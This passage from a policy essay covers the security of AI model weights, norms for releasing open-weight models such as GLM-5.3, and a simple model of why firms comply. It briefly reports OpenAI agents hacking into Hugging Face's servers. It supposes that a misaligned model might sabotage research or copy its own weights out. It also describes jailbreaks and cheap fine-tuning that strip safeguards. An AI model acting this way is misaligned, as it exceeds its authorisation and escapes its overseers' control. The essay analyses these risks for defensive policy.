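RAND suggests allowing each of these researchers one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a dishonest researcher acting alone would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte. But an attacker who controlled 50 accounts, RAND's example of a sensible maximum, could do it in 20 months, so the cap on people matters as much as the cap on data. RAND also advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size, because a compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well. On that assumption,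 the lone researcher would need about eight years. This approach relies on the weights being very large, and RAND acknowledges that it might fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that no company could secure its weights without cutting access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting output, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The figures of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore a compromise, and nobody has shown that access for 100 people is safe while access for 150 is not. The figures are still useful in a norm because an auditor can check them by counting the people with access.

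At the top of the scale, Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that touches the weights inside a "weight enclave", a closed area within an already isolated network. Developers would have to test and sign code before running it there, rather than writing and running it interactively. Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted grade of staff.

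### Turning levels into usable text

To adopt a security level, a company's security team needs a list of actions specific enough for someone to check. An online security tool from RAND includes the control "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only", along with the threats it reduces. That is a start, but the control doesn't limit who can be authorised, so a company could comply while giving everyone access.

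Both of the main texts from 2026 build on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of its controls are short instructions with blanks. For example, one is to install access control vestibules (small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop people from following each other in), with the locations left blank. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the blank with every entrance to and exit from the protected areas. A set of such answers, with added guidance, is called an overlay, and it lets a company that already uses the catalogue see what is new.

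RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, contains 262 controls adapted from the catalogue. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. That number is roughly consistent with the 2024 scores, which put 30 methods within reach of attackers below the state classes. RAND estimates that a company can put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

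RAND now calls SL3 a "standardized framework", though it earlier insisted that the benchmarks were only a guide. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the norm has become much more precise, but its obligation and delegation have not changed. A list of 262 controls also makes partial compliance visible, since a company can say which ones it has finished. The number finished is less informative, because a company with 261 of them may lack the one that would have stopped an attacker. In 2024 RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses.

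The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, drafted the standard for SL5. It has about 100 technical participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are listed as contributors, though being listed does not mean endorsing the whole text. Version 0.1 of the standard is a partial overlay, which Thiergart and colleagues limited to things a company has to plan years ahead. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it cannot easily turn an ordinary data centre into a secure one or add a missing feature to a chip. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

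Most of the draft therefore concerns buildings, hardware and staff. Protected areas would follow the construction standard US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them, which current commercial chips do not fully do. Because such features take years to develop, Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to approach chipmakers while designs can still change. Staff would fall into five grades, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher grade.

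Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They require companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on AI systems, but say that no available method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. They are unsure whether any long-distance network link can withstand attacks by a leading state. If none can, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

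### What the measures cost

Security costs are modest at the lower levels. RAND advises companies at SL1 to buy existing security products, since homemade ones are more likely to introduce new flaws. For the top level, SL5, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale data centres would need tens of billions of dollars, and proposed that the US government own them. That figure is large even for this industry, but some of the money would presumably buy computing capacity that developers need anyway, so the extra cost of security is probably smaller.

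The staffing requirement rises steeply too. One person can be the whole security team at SL1. At SL3, RAND asks for at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and at SL4 for about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt first-hand with state-level hackers. For a developer with more than 2,000 employees, the 5% rule means more than 100 people at SL3. SL3 also takes up the time of staff outside the security team, since everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems goes through extensive screening every six months.

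The loss of research speed is harder to estimate and probably matters most to companies. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings would break the SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights. Researchers would have to adapt the tools or use them on an isolated network. SL3 also requires a security review before sensitive actions. At SL4, any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that more people have a chance to notice if it is malicious. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review at this level because they depend on so much outside code.

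At least one developer has now given a concrete figure for how long security work can delay training. According to an Israeli news report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened restrictions on its development computers. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it makes sacrifices, and the six weeks do not correspond to any particular security level. Still, a delay of that length is a real disadvantage for a company whose competitors are not delaying.

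Nevo doubts that companies will pay such costs on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. He pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for some models that could help cause mass casualties. He proposes developing the tools and facilities now without requiring anyone to use them yet. This preparation does not slow research, but it leaves open who would decide to use the tools, and when.

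### Whether a company can withstand a leading state

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed widely about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. In 2025 Nevo still held that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from such an operation.

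RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that companies or governments can build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. The facilities would run trained models but not train new ones. Their design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that stays fixed, and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

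These positions differ less than they appear to. It seems feasible to guard a finished model that serves a few users and rarely changes. A frontier developer has a harder job, because it constantly trains new models, lets researchers experiment on them and sells access to millions of people. The model most worth stealing is often the newest one, which researchers are still working on. The SL5 Task Force is trying to solve this problem, and it accepts that government may have to help.

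The dispute became more public in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said both companies rated at or slightly below SL3. Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3.

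Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged there that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. In reply to the December report, Anthropic said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema. ynet notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep such a theft secret.

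Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the charge that it has not reached SL4 or SL5, because companies cannot run counterintelligence operations and lack governments' classified information about attackers. It is weaker for SL3, which concerns criminals and insiders. RAND said in 2024 that its priority measures, such as centralising copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access, were feasible within a year. More than two years later, the two best-known developers had apparently not clearly reached SL3. In their defence, RAND's detailed list of controls was only a few months old, and "at or slightly below" SL3 is close to the target.

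The Free Press Journal quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as concluding that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wanted the government to do more, by providing classified threat assessments and expertise. A legal requirement could help at SL3, because a company can reach that level with its own money and staff and the obstacle is mostly willingness. At SL5, a requirement would achieve little without the government's help.

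Some companies may also have to protect their weights from their own governments. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. Weights would be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services conduct cyber or physical operations domestically.

### What weight security leaves exposed

Even perfect security for the weights would not stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A competitor can pay for access to a closed model and train an imitation on the outputs it receives. The imitation is usually weaker, but the competitor may still gain some of the valuable abilities that the developer's security is meant to protect, without breaking into a computer.

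RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors. Under its SL3 benchmark, the developer limits how many requests an account can make and watches for suspicious patterns across all accounts, because an attacker may spread requests over many fake users. But RAND considers its AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others, and strict limits would also annoy legitimate customers. Isolation works much better for a model the developer uses only internally, so Thiergart and colleagues list such a model's outputs, as well as its weights, among the things to protect.

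Research know-how can leak too, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a separate scale for it. The paper's term "algorithmic insights" means the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A rival who learned the latest techniques would still have to pay for training, but could train a better model for the same money.

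Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is small and lives in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Limiting the data that leaves the building doesn't stop an employee from explaining an idea in conversation. An employee may also give away something important in a conference talk without meaning any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights can leak, and the people they consulted considered human weaknesses highly exploitable by every class of attacker.

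Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same classes of attacker as the weight levels. A company has to secure the underlying model's weights to an appropriate level first. It might choose level 4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. The main method is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important technique. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good corporate practice, but they say the top levels could require isolated offices and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

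Those restrictions would probably be more unpopular than anything in the weight levels. Most engineers can do their jobs without reading the weights, but researchers learn by talking to one another, and many expect to publish. Compartments could also make mistakes harder to catch, since fewer colleagues would see the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve this treatment and leave companies to weigh the drawbacks.

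The model itself may also be an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to use their models for more and more of their own research, which means giving the models access to internal systems. A model whose aims differ from its developer's, or one that an attacker has tampered with, might sabotage that research or try to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Background checks and the threat of prosecution don't work against a model, but many technical measures against human insiders still apply, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. In the draft standard, experiments that models run on their own take place in confined environments, away from the enclaves that hold the weights. Version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, but Thiergart and colleagues expect to address them in later versions.

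## What a norm for sharing weights asks for

There is no equivalent of RAND's security levels for deciding who may have a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the industry had no common standard for releasing advanced models openly, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a detailed attempt at a standard. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer should test before it releases weights and how it should choose a form of release. Z.ai publishes the weights of its own models, so it knows the problem well but also has a commercial interest in rules that allow such releases.

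### Five ways of sharing weights

Developers share weights in at least five ways, which leave them with very different amounts of control. The last column of the table describes what a norm could reasonably recommend in each case.

| Who gets access | What the developer still controls | What a norm could require |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone (public release) | Only its own later versions | Thorough testing and documentation before release |
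| Anyone who accepts a licence | Legal claims against people who break the terms | Hosting sites that keep the terms attached to modified versions |
| A cloud company or customer, on its own machines | What the contract allows, and the decryption key if the weights stay encrypted | Security as good as the developer's, and a right to inspect it |
| Approved researchers | The choice of researchers, and much more if they work on its servers | Work on the developer's servers unless a project needs a copy |
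| Government evaluators | Nearly everything, if they test through an API | Versions without safeguards, and strict security for any copy |

After publicly releasing a model's weights, a developer can still publish a corrected version. But Tse and colleagues point out that only users who choose to install that version will have the correction, whereas the developer of a closed model can update it for everyone at once.

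Licences add little control over people who intend to break them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that its models had been used for Chinese military purposes. Licence terms also tend to get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, could check who downloads the riskiest ones and watch for misuse. These sites can do this only for copies they distribute.

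Copies of weights on customers' machines are a growing issue. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, customers are asking AI developers to let them run valuable frontier models on infrastructure they control, including clouds in their own countries. A customer can promise in a contract to secure its copy well, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing that promise once the weights have left its own systems. If a government applies export controls to weights, the developer may also need permission to send them abroad.

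Tse and colleagues note that parts of interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, require direct access to the weights, so an API is not enough. The LLaMA leak showed the danger of sending out copies, and researchers could probably do most of this work on the developer's own servers. However, the developer could then watch what its critics are doing, and researchers who depend on continued access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

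Government evaluators do not necessarily need the weights either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For its capability tests, it used versions of three closed models without the separate filters that normally surround them, but it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. To test a model without those refusals, an evaluator has to retrain it, which usually means holding the weights or working where they are. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors of open-weight models to have full access. A norm could require developers to give auditors this access well before the release date, on condition that they guard their copy as though the release might never happen, since a bad audit should stop it.

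### From GPT-2 to graded openness

Staged release of language models dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so it first published a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built similar models, which suggested that one company's caution would achieve little unless others shared it.

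In May 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford called for community norms on releasing models, and proposed a review board to consider releases case by case. Developers have mostly continued to make those decisions themselves. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidance that varied with a model's capabilities and form of release. It advised developers of frontier models to begin with restricted access and staged release, and to consider releasing weights openly once they had shown they could manage the risks. In 2024 the Partnership extended its advice to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, since each can do things the original developer cannot.

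NTIA's report followed in July 2024. It recommended that the US government not restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. It also recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. These recommendations were based on the models of 2024, which were far less capable than those of 2026. NTIA's method of comparing each release with what is already available is now more useful than its conclusion.

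Later proposals treat openness as a matter of degree. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should open their models only as far as they could demonstrate safety. Tse and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure.

### The decision rule

Under most of the recent proposals, the developer tests the model with its safeguards removed, compares the result with what people can already get, and releases the model in stages if the added risk is more than small.

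Testers should remove a model's safeguards because attackers will. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can even get the model to write the examples. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge are not much more robust. Researchers have broken some of the best ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Testers should therefore fine-tune the model for harm themselves, or edit its weights directly, and measure what it can then do. OpenAI did this in 2025 with one of its open-weight models, tailoring it for biological and cyber misuse and comparing it with other open and closed models.

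It matters who is likely to make such modifications. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. They point out that looking at each group separately is misleading, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download.

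Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that does seem to survive release, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has nothing to reactivate. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt, and no one has established exactly which training material produces which abilities. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

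The comparison in the second step depends heavily on the baseline. Tse and colleagues compare a release with the best closed models. One that exceeds them calls for the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit, one that matches them calls for standard tests, and one well below them calls for lighter checks. This baseline probably understates the risk of a model that only matches the closed frontier, because criminals can't really use a closed model that refuses to help them and whose developer can ban them. The better baseline for misuse is the most capable model that an attacker can already use freely, which will usually be an open one with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by arguing that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

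The baseline also rises with each release, so small steps can still add up. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A stricter norm could fix the baseline for a year at a time.

For the third step, they sort models into zones. A model is in the green zone if even its maliciously modified versions would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for example to vetted researchers or API users, while it evaluates whether to go further. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Staging helps only until the weights are public. It gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to notice problems. It also lets the developer hold back a model that is too dangerous today but may be acceptable later, once companies have repaired their software or more gene synthesis firms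 screen their orders.

The zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that combines the model's capabilities, the likely attackers, the conditions of use and society's ability to cope. They accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. This imprecision may be unavoidable while the science is so immature, but it means developers judge their own models by a standard loose enough to permit most answers. In Abbott and Snidal's terms for soft law, the rule is low on precision as well as obligation. A norm could compensate by requiring developers to publish their test results and choice of baseline, so that outsiders can at least dispute them.

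### GLM-5.3 as a worked example

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, is a good test case for the rule. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of staged release. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, gives a baseline because anyone could download it from June and several organisations had tested it.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model performed like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

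GLM-5.2 did less well on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that it had comparable technical depth on short tasks but solved none of the challenges in a suite of long, connected attacks, where GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% of the available points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57%.

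The safety non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A somewhat weaker model that does whatever it is asked may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

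CAISI's results seem to conflict with this, since GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests in one test, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But CAISI wrote those requests to state a harmful or unauthorised purpose, which an attacker can leave out. The model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work but state no such purpose. In any case, refusals are weak evidence about an open-weight model, and CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

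CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals. This probably made little difference to the ExploitBench score, because the model did not refuse those tasks. The bigger gap was that the tests could not show what skills further training might add. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. So anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 and had enough money and expertise could have given it GLM-5.3's hacking skills. A test that only removes refusals would have missed this. To find the worst case, testers also have to try adding skills, and few evaluators can afford to do that on the scale of a well-funded company.

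Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. It was therefore close to the best closed models and well ahead of the models attackers could previously download. On Tse and colleagues' scale, it warranted at least standardised tests, and arguably a third-party audit.

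Z.ai released the model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights once it considered its safety evaluations complete. This differed substantially from publishing everything on the first day. But Tse and colleagues do not report what the evaluations found or which zone the model fell into, so readers cannot tell from their account whether the evaluations could have stopped the release.

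The head start for defenders was also short. Axios described the partner programme on 14 August, and by 17 September CAISI had published an assessment calling GLM-5.3 an open-weight model, so the partners had about five weeks at most. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those defenders had several months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

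In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models. The comparison probably describes the two products fairly. It is less relevant to whether Z.ai should have published the weights, because stronger refusals would have delayed a competent attacker only briefly. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

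### The dispute of July 2026

GLM-5.3 appeared shortly after a public argument about open weights. In July 2026, reports circulated that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by sharing the industry letter against prohibiting open weights (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories. The list grew to more than 250 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

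The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model or paying a frontier developer for every task. Customers can keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they point out that closed models can also be breached, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few closed models support much of the economy, each one is a single point of failure. Open models let many more people look for flaws.

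They also have a good example of open weights helping defenders, although it is not in the letter. CBS News reported that after OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Safeguards that cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder hinder defenders who follow the rules.

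Amodei's reply, published by Anthropic, also rejected a ban. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because the ban would rarely apply to them. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought tests should determine whether open models are riskier, rather than anyone assuming the answer.

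He disputed the claim that wide access generally favours defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. This seems a stronger point than the general argument on either side. The signatories' case is more plausible for hacking, because software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. A norm on sharing could reasonably be more permissive about hacking skills than about the ability to design pathogens.

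Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, so both can gain when many organisations run their own models. Anthropic gains if open competitors face more scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Axios had grouped OpenAI with Anthropic in this dispute two days before the date on the letter that OpenAI later signed.

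OpenAI's signature is less surprising given how much the two texts have in common. Neither supports a ban, and the signatories also call for rigorous evaluation. But the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, while Amodei wants a required test before release. Amodei has the better argument here, because waiting for demonstrated harm works for products that a company can recall, and a company can't recall weights it has released.

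However, his proposal would affect open models more than closed ones, even though the requirement is the same for both. If evaluators test every model as its developer deploys it, they credit open models with safeguards that will not last, but if they remove the safeguards first, they fail closed models for capabilities that users may never reach. The sensible approach is to test each model in the condition in which attackers will meet it, and open models will then fail at a lower level of capability. That may be the right result, but developers of open models have reason to notice this unequal effect.

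Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. American law cannot compel a Chinese developer to test a model before publishing it in China. Chinese developers can at least adopt a voluntary norm, and Z.ai helped write a framework, which suggests that some of them are interested.

### Whether withholding weights makes things worse

Another objection is that restricting access pushes AI use to places where nobody can see it. Gomes (2026) makes this argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* from the perspective of countries that cannot train frontier models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For most other countries, an open-weight model they can adapt and run locally is one of the few ways to avoid depending on a foreign company. If frontier developers stop publishing weights, Gomes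 expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds, and suppliers outside Western regulation.

His evidence is suggestive but indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls in 2024 and 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions on things they want. Neither case involved withheld weights or shows that evasion cancelled out the benefit of the restriction. Smuggled chips, for example, are expensive and scarce, which was partly the purpose of the controls.

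Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not address how easily people can undo safety training. He cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten examples for less than $0.20, using a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through an API. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too, but OpenAI could screen the training examples that customers uploaded and withdraw a model if it found that a customer had undone the safety training. A developer can't do either once it has published its weights.

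The more useful part of Gomes's argument is his objection to restrictions "without governed alternatives". He expects less activity to move out of sight if governments or companies offer subsidised access to models in monitored clouds. A norm that asks developers to withhold dangerous models could also ask them to provide affordable access for universities, hospitals and governments in poorer countries. This would not satisfy a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers, which could reasonably prefer a weaker open model to a better one that someone else can switch off.

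### Technical custody

Gomes would rather put safeguards in the hardware, so that models can spread widely while chips verify how people run them. A developer that supplies weights to a customer could use a narrower form of this idea called technical custody, which keeps the weights encrypted except on hardware the developer has approved. The developer would then no longer have to trust the customer to keep the contract.

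In 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for sharing weights called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer sends encrypted weights and signs a list of conditions for unlocking them. To run the model, the customer's machine first requests a single-use challenge from a separate service, the key broker. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, then produce an attestation, a signed record of the hardware and the software running on it. The attestation includes the challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse an old one. The broker checks the signatures and whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them. It sends the decryption key, in a form that only that machine can open, only if these checks pass and the attestation meets the developer's conditions. The developer can also withdraw access later.

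Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which is evidence that the parts can work together on real equipment. The public version provides outsiders with much less evidence, because it runs the broker and the customer's machine as a single ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. Its test suite has 91 checks, all of which pass, but they test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the verification of AI chips, so the hardware still has to be tested separately.

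A more basic weakness is that the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature comes from a sound chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's secret key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. The problem is worse here because the customer has the machine and employs the guards who, in an ordinary data centre, would keep an attacker away from the chip. If the customer extracts the weights, withdrawing the key does not stop the customer from using them.

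The demonstration also did not show that custody works for a frontier model. Tse and colleagues discuss similar methods, such as encrypting weights and managing keys inside AI chips, and write that nobody has demonstrated them at that scale. A large model runs across many chips, which must exchange data without exposing it. Custody also does not stop others from using the model's outputs to distill it.

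Technical custody replaces trust in the customer with trust in the chipmaker, the broker and whoever wrote the approved software. This is probably worthwhile when the customer is a bank or a friendly government that wants a model in its own building, since these customers have reputations to protect and are unlikely to attack the chips. A norm could require custody for their copies now, along with a hardware test by someone other than the vendor. It could not yet rely on custody alone to protect weights from a hostile state that owns the machines.

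Custody also can't replace public release, because a model that users need the developer's permission to start each time is not open-weight in the usual sense, and they lose the independence that Gomes and the letter's signatories value. Gomes's broader proposal would apply checks to the chips, limit the computing power available to unverified work, and give oversight to an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He acknowledges that monitoring what people compute raises civil liberties questions, and that the world would still have a large stock of older chips without such features. The weights already in circulation would run on those chips.

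## Why companies might follow a norm that no one enforces

A developer that wants to meet RAND's SL3 has to hire security staff and slow its researchers down, and one that withholds a model's weights may lose users to competitors that publish theirs. No enforcement body can make a company do either, but a company may still do so if it benefits enough itself, fears the consequences of being caught falling short, or expects its rivals to do the same. A simple model with invented numbers helps separate these reasons.

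### A model of compliance

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to strengthen the security of its weights. Doing so costs c and brings the firm a private benefit b. If it falls short instead, outsiders notice with probability q, and the firm then loses r in business, staff or political goodwill. Its expected loss from falling short is qr, so it complies when

b + qr ≥ c

Society gains a further amount e from attacks that never happen. The firm ignores e because other people receive it.

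Let c = 100, b = 60 and r = 200, in millions of dollars. If q is 0.1, the left side is 60 + 20 = 80, which is less than c, so the firm refuses. If q is 0.3, it is 60 + 60 = 120, so the firm complies. The firm's decision changes at q = 0.2. For society, compliance is worth its cost once e reaches 40, but at q = 0.1 the firm would refuse even if e were 10,000.

Competition complicates this, because rivals that do not comply can release products sooner. Suppose a firm loses a further d = 40 if it complies and its rivals do not. The table gives the firm's expected result in each case.

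| What the firm does | Rivals comply | Rivals do not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | −40 | −80 |
| Refuses, with q = 0.1 | −20 | −20 |
| Refuses, with q = 0.3 | −60 | −60 |

At q = 0.3, each firm does best by copying its rivals. There are two stable outcomes, one in which all the firms comply and one in which none do. Every firm prefers the first, but they can get stuck in the second because no firm wants to comply alone. A firm that is unsure about its rivals will comply only if it thinks they are at least 50% likely to do so. A published norm can help even without a penalty, because it gives firms a level of security to converge on and a reason to expect that others will. In a fiercer race, with d at 100, a firm would have to be at least 80% sure that its rivals would comply.

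At q = 0.1, the firm refuses whatever its rivals do. The firms are also better off as a group if none of them comply, since most of the harm falls on outsiders. This is free-riding, and no amount of confidence in one another will fix it. So an unenforced norm can solve a coordination problem, but it can't solve pure free-riding unless something also raises q, r or b. (Above q = 0.4, the firm complies even if its rivals do not.)

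A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models a race between two AI developers and finds similar cases, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. In "Trust", both developers would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In "Preemption", both race. A larger prize for the winner narrows the conditions under which any agreement is rational, much as a larger d does here.

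Real firms don't know q, can comply partly, and watch each other for years rather than choosing once. Some developers' safety frameworks have clauses that relax their commitments if rivals do not make similar ones, which is roughly how a firm at q = 0.3 should behave.

### Where the benefits and penalties come from

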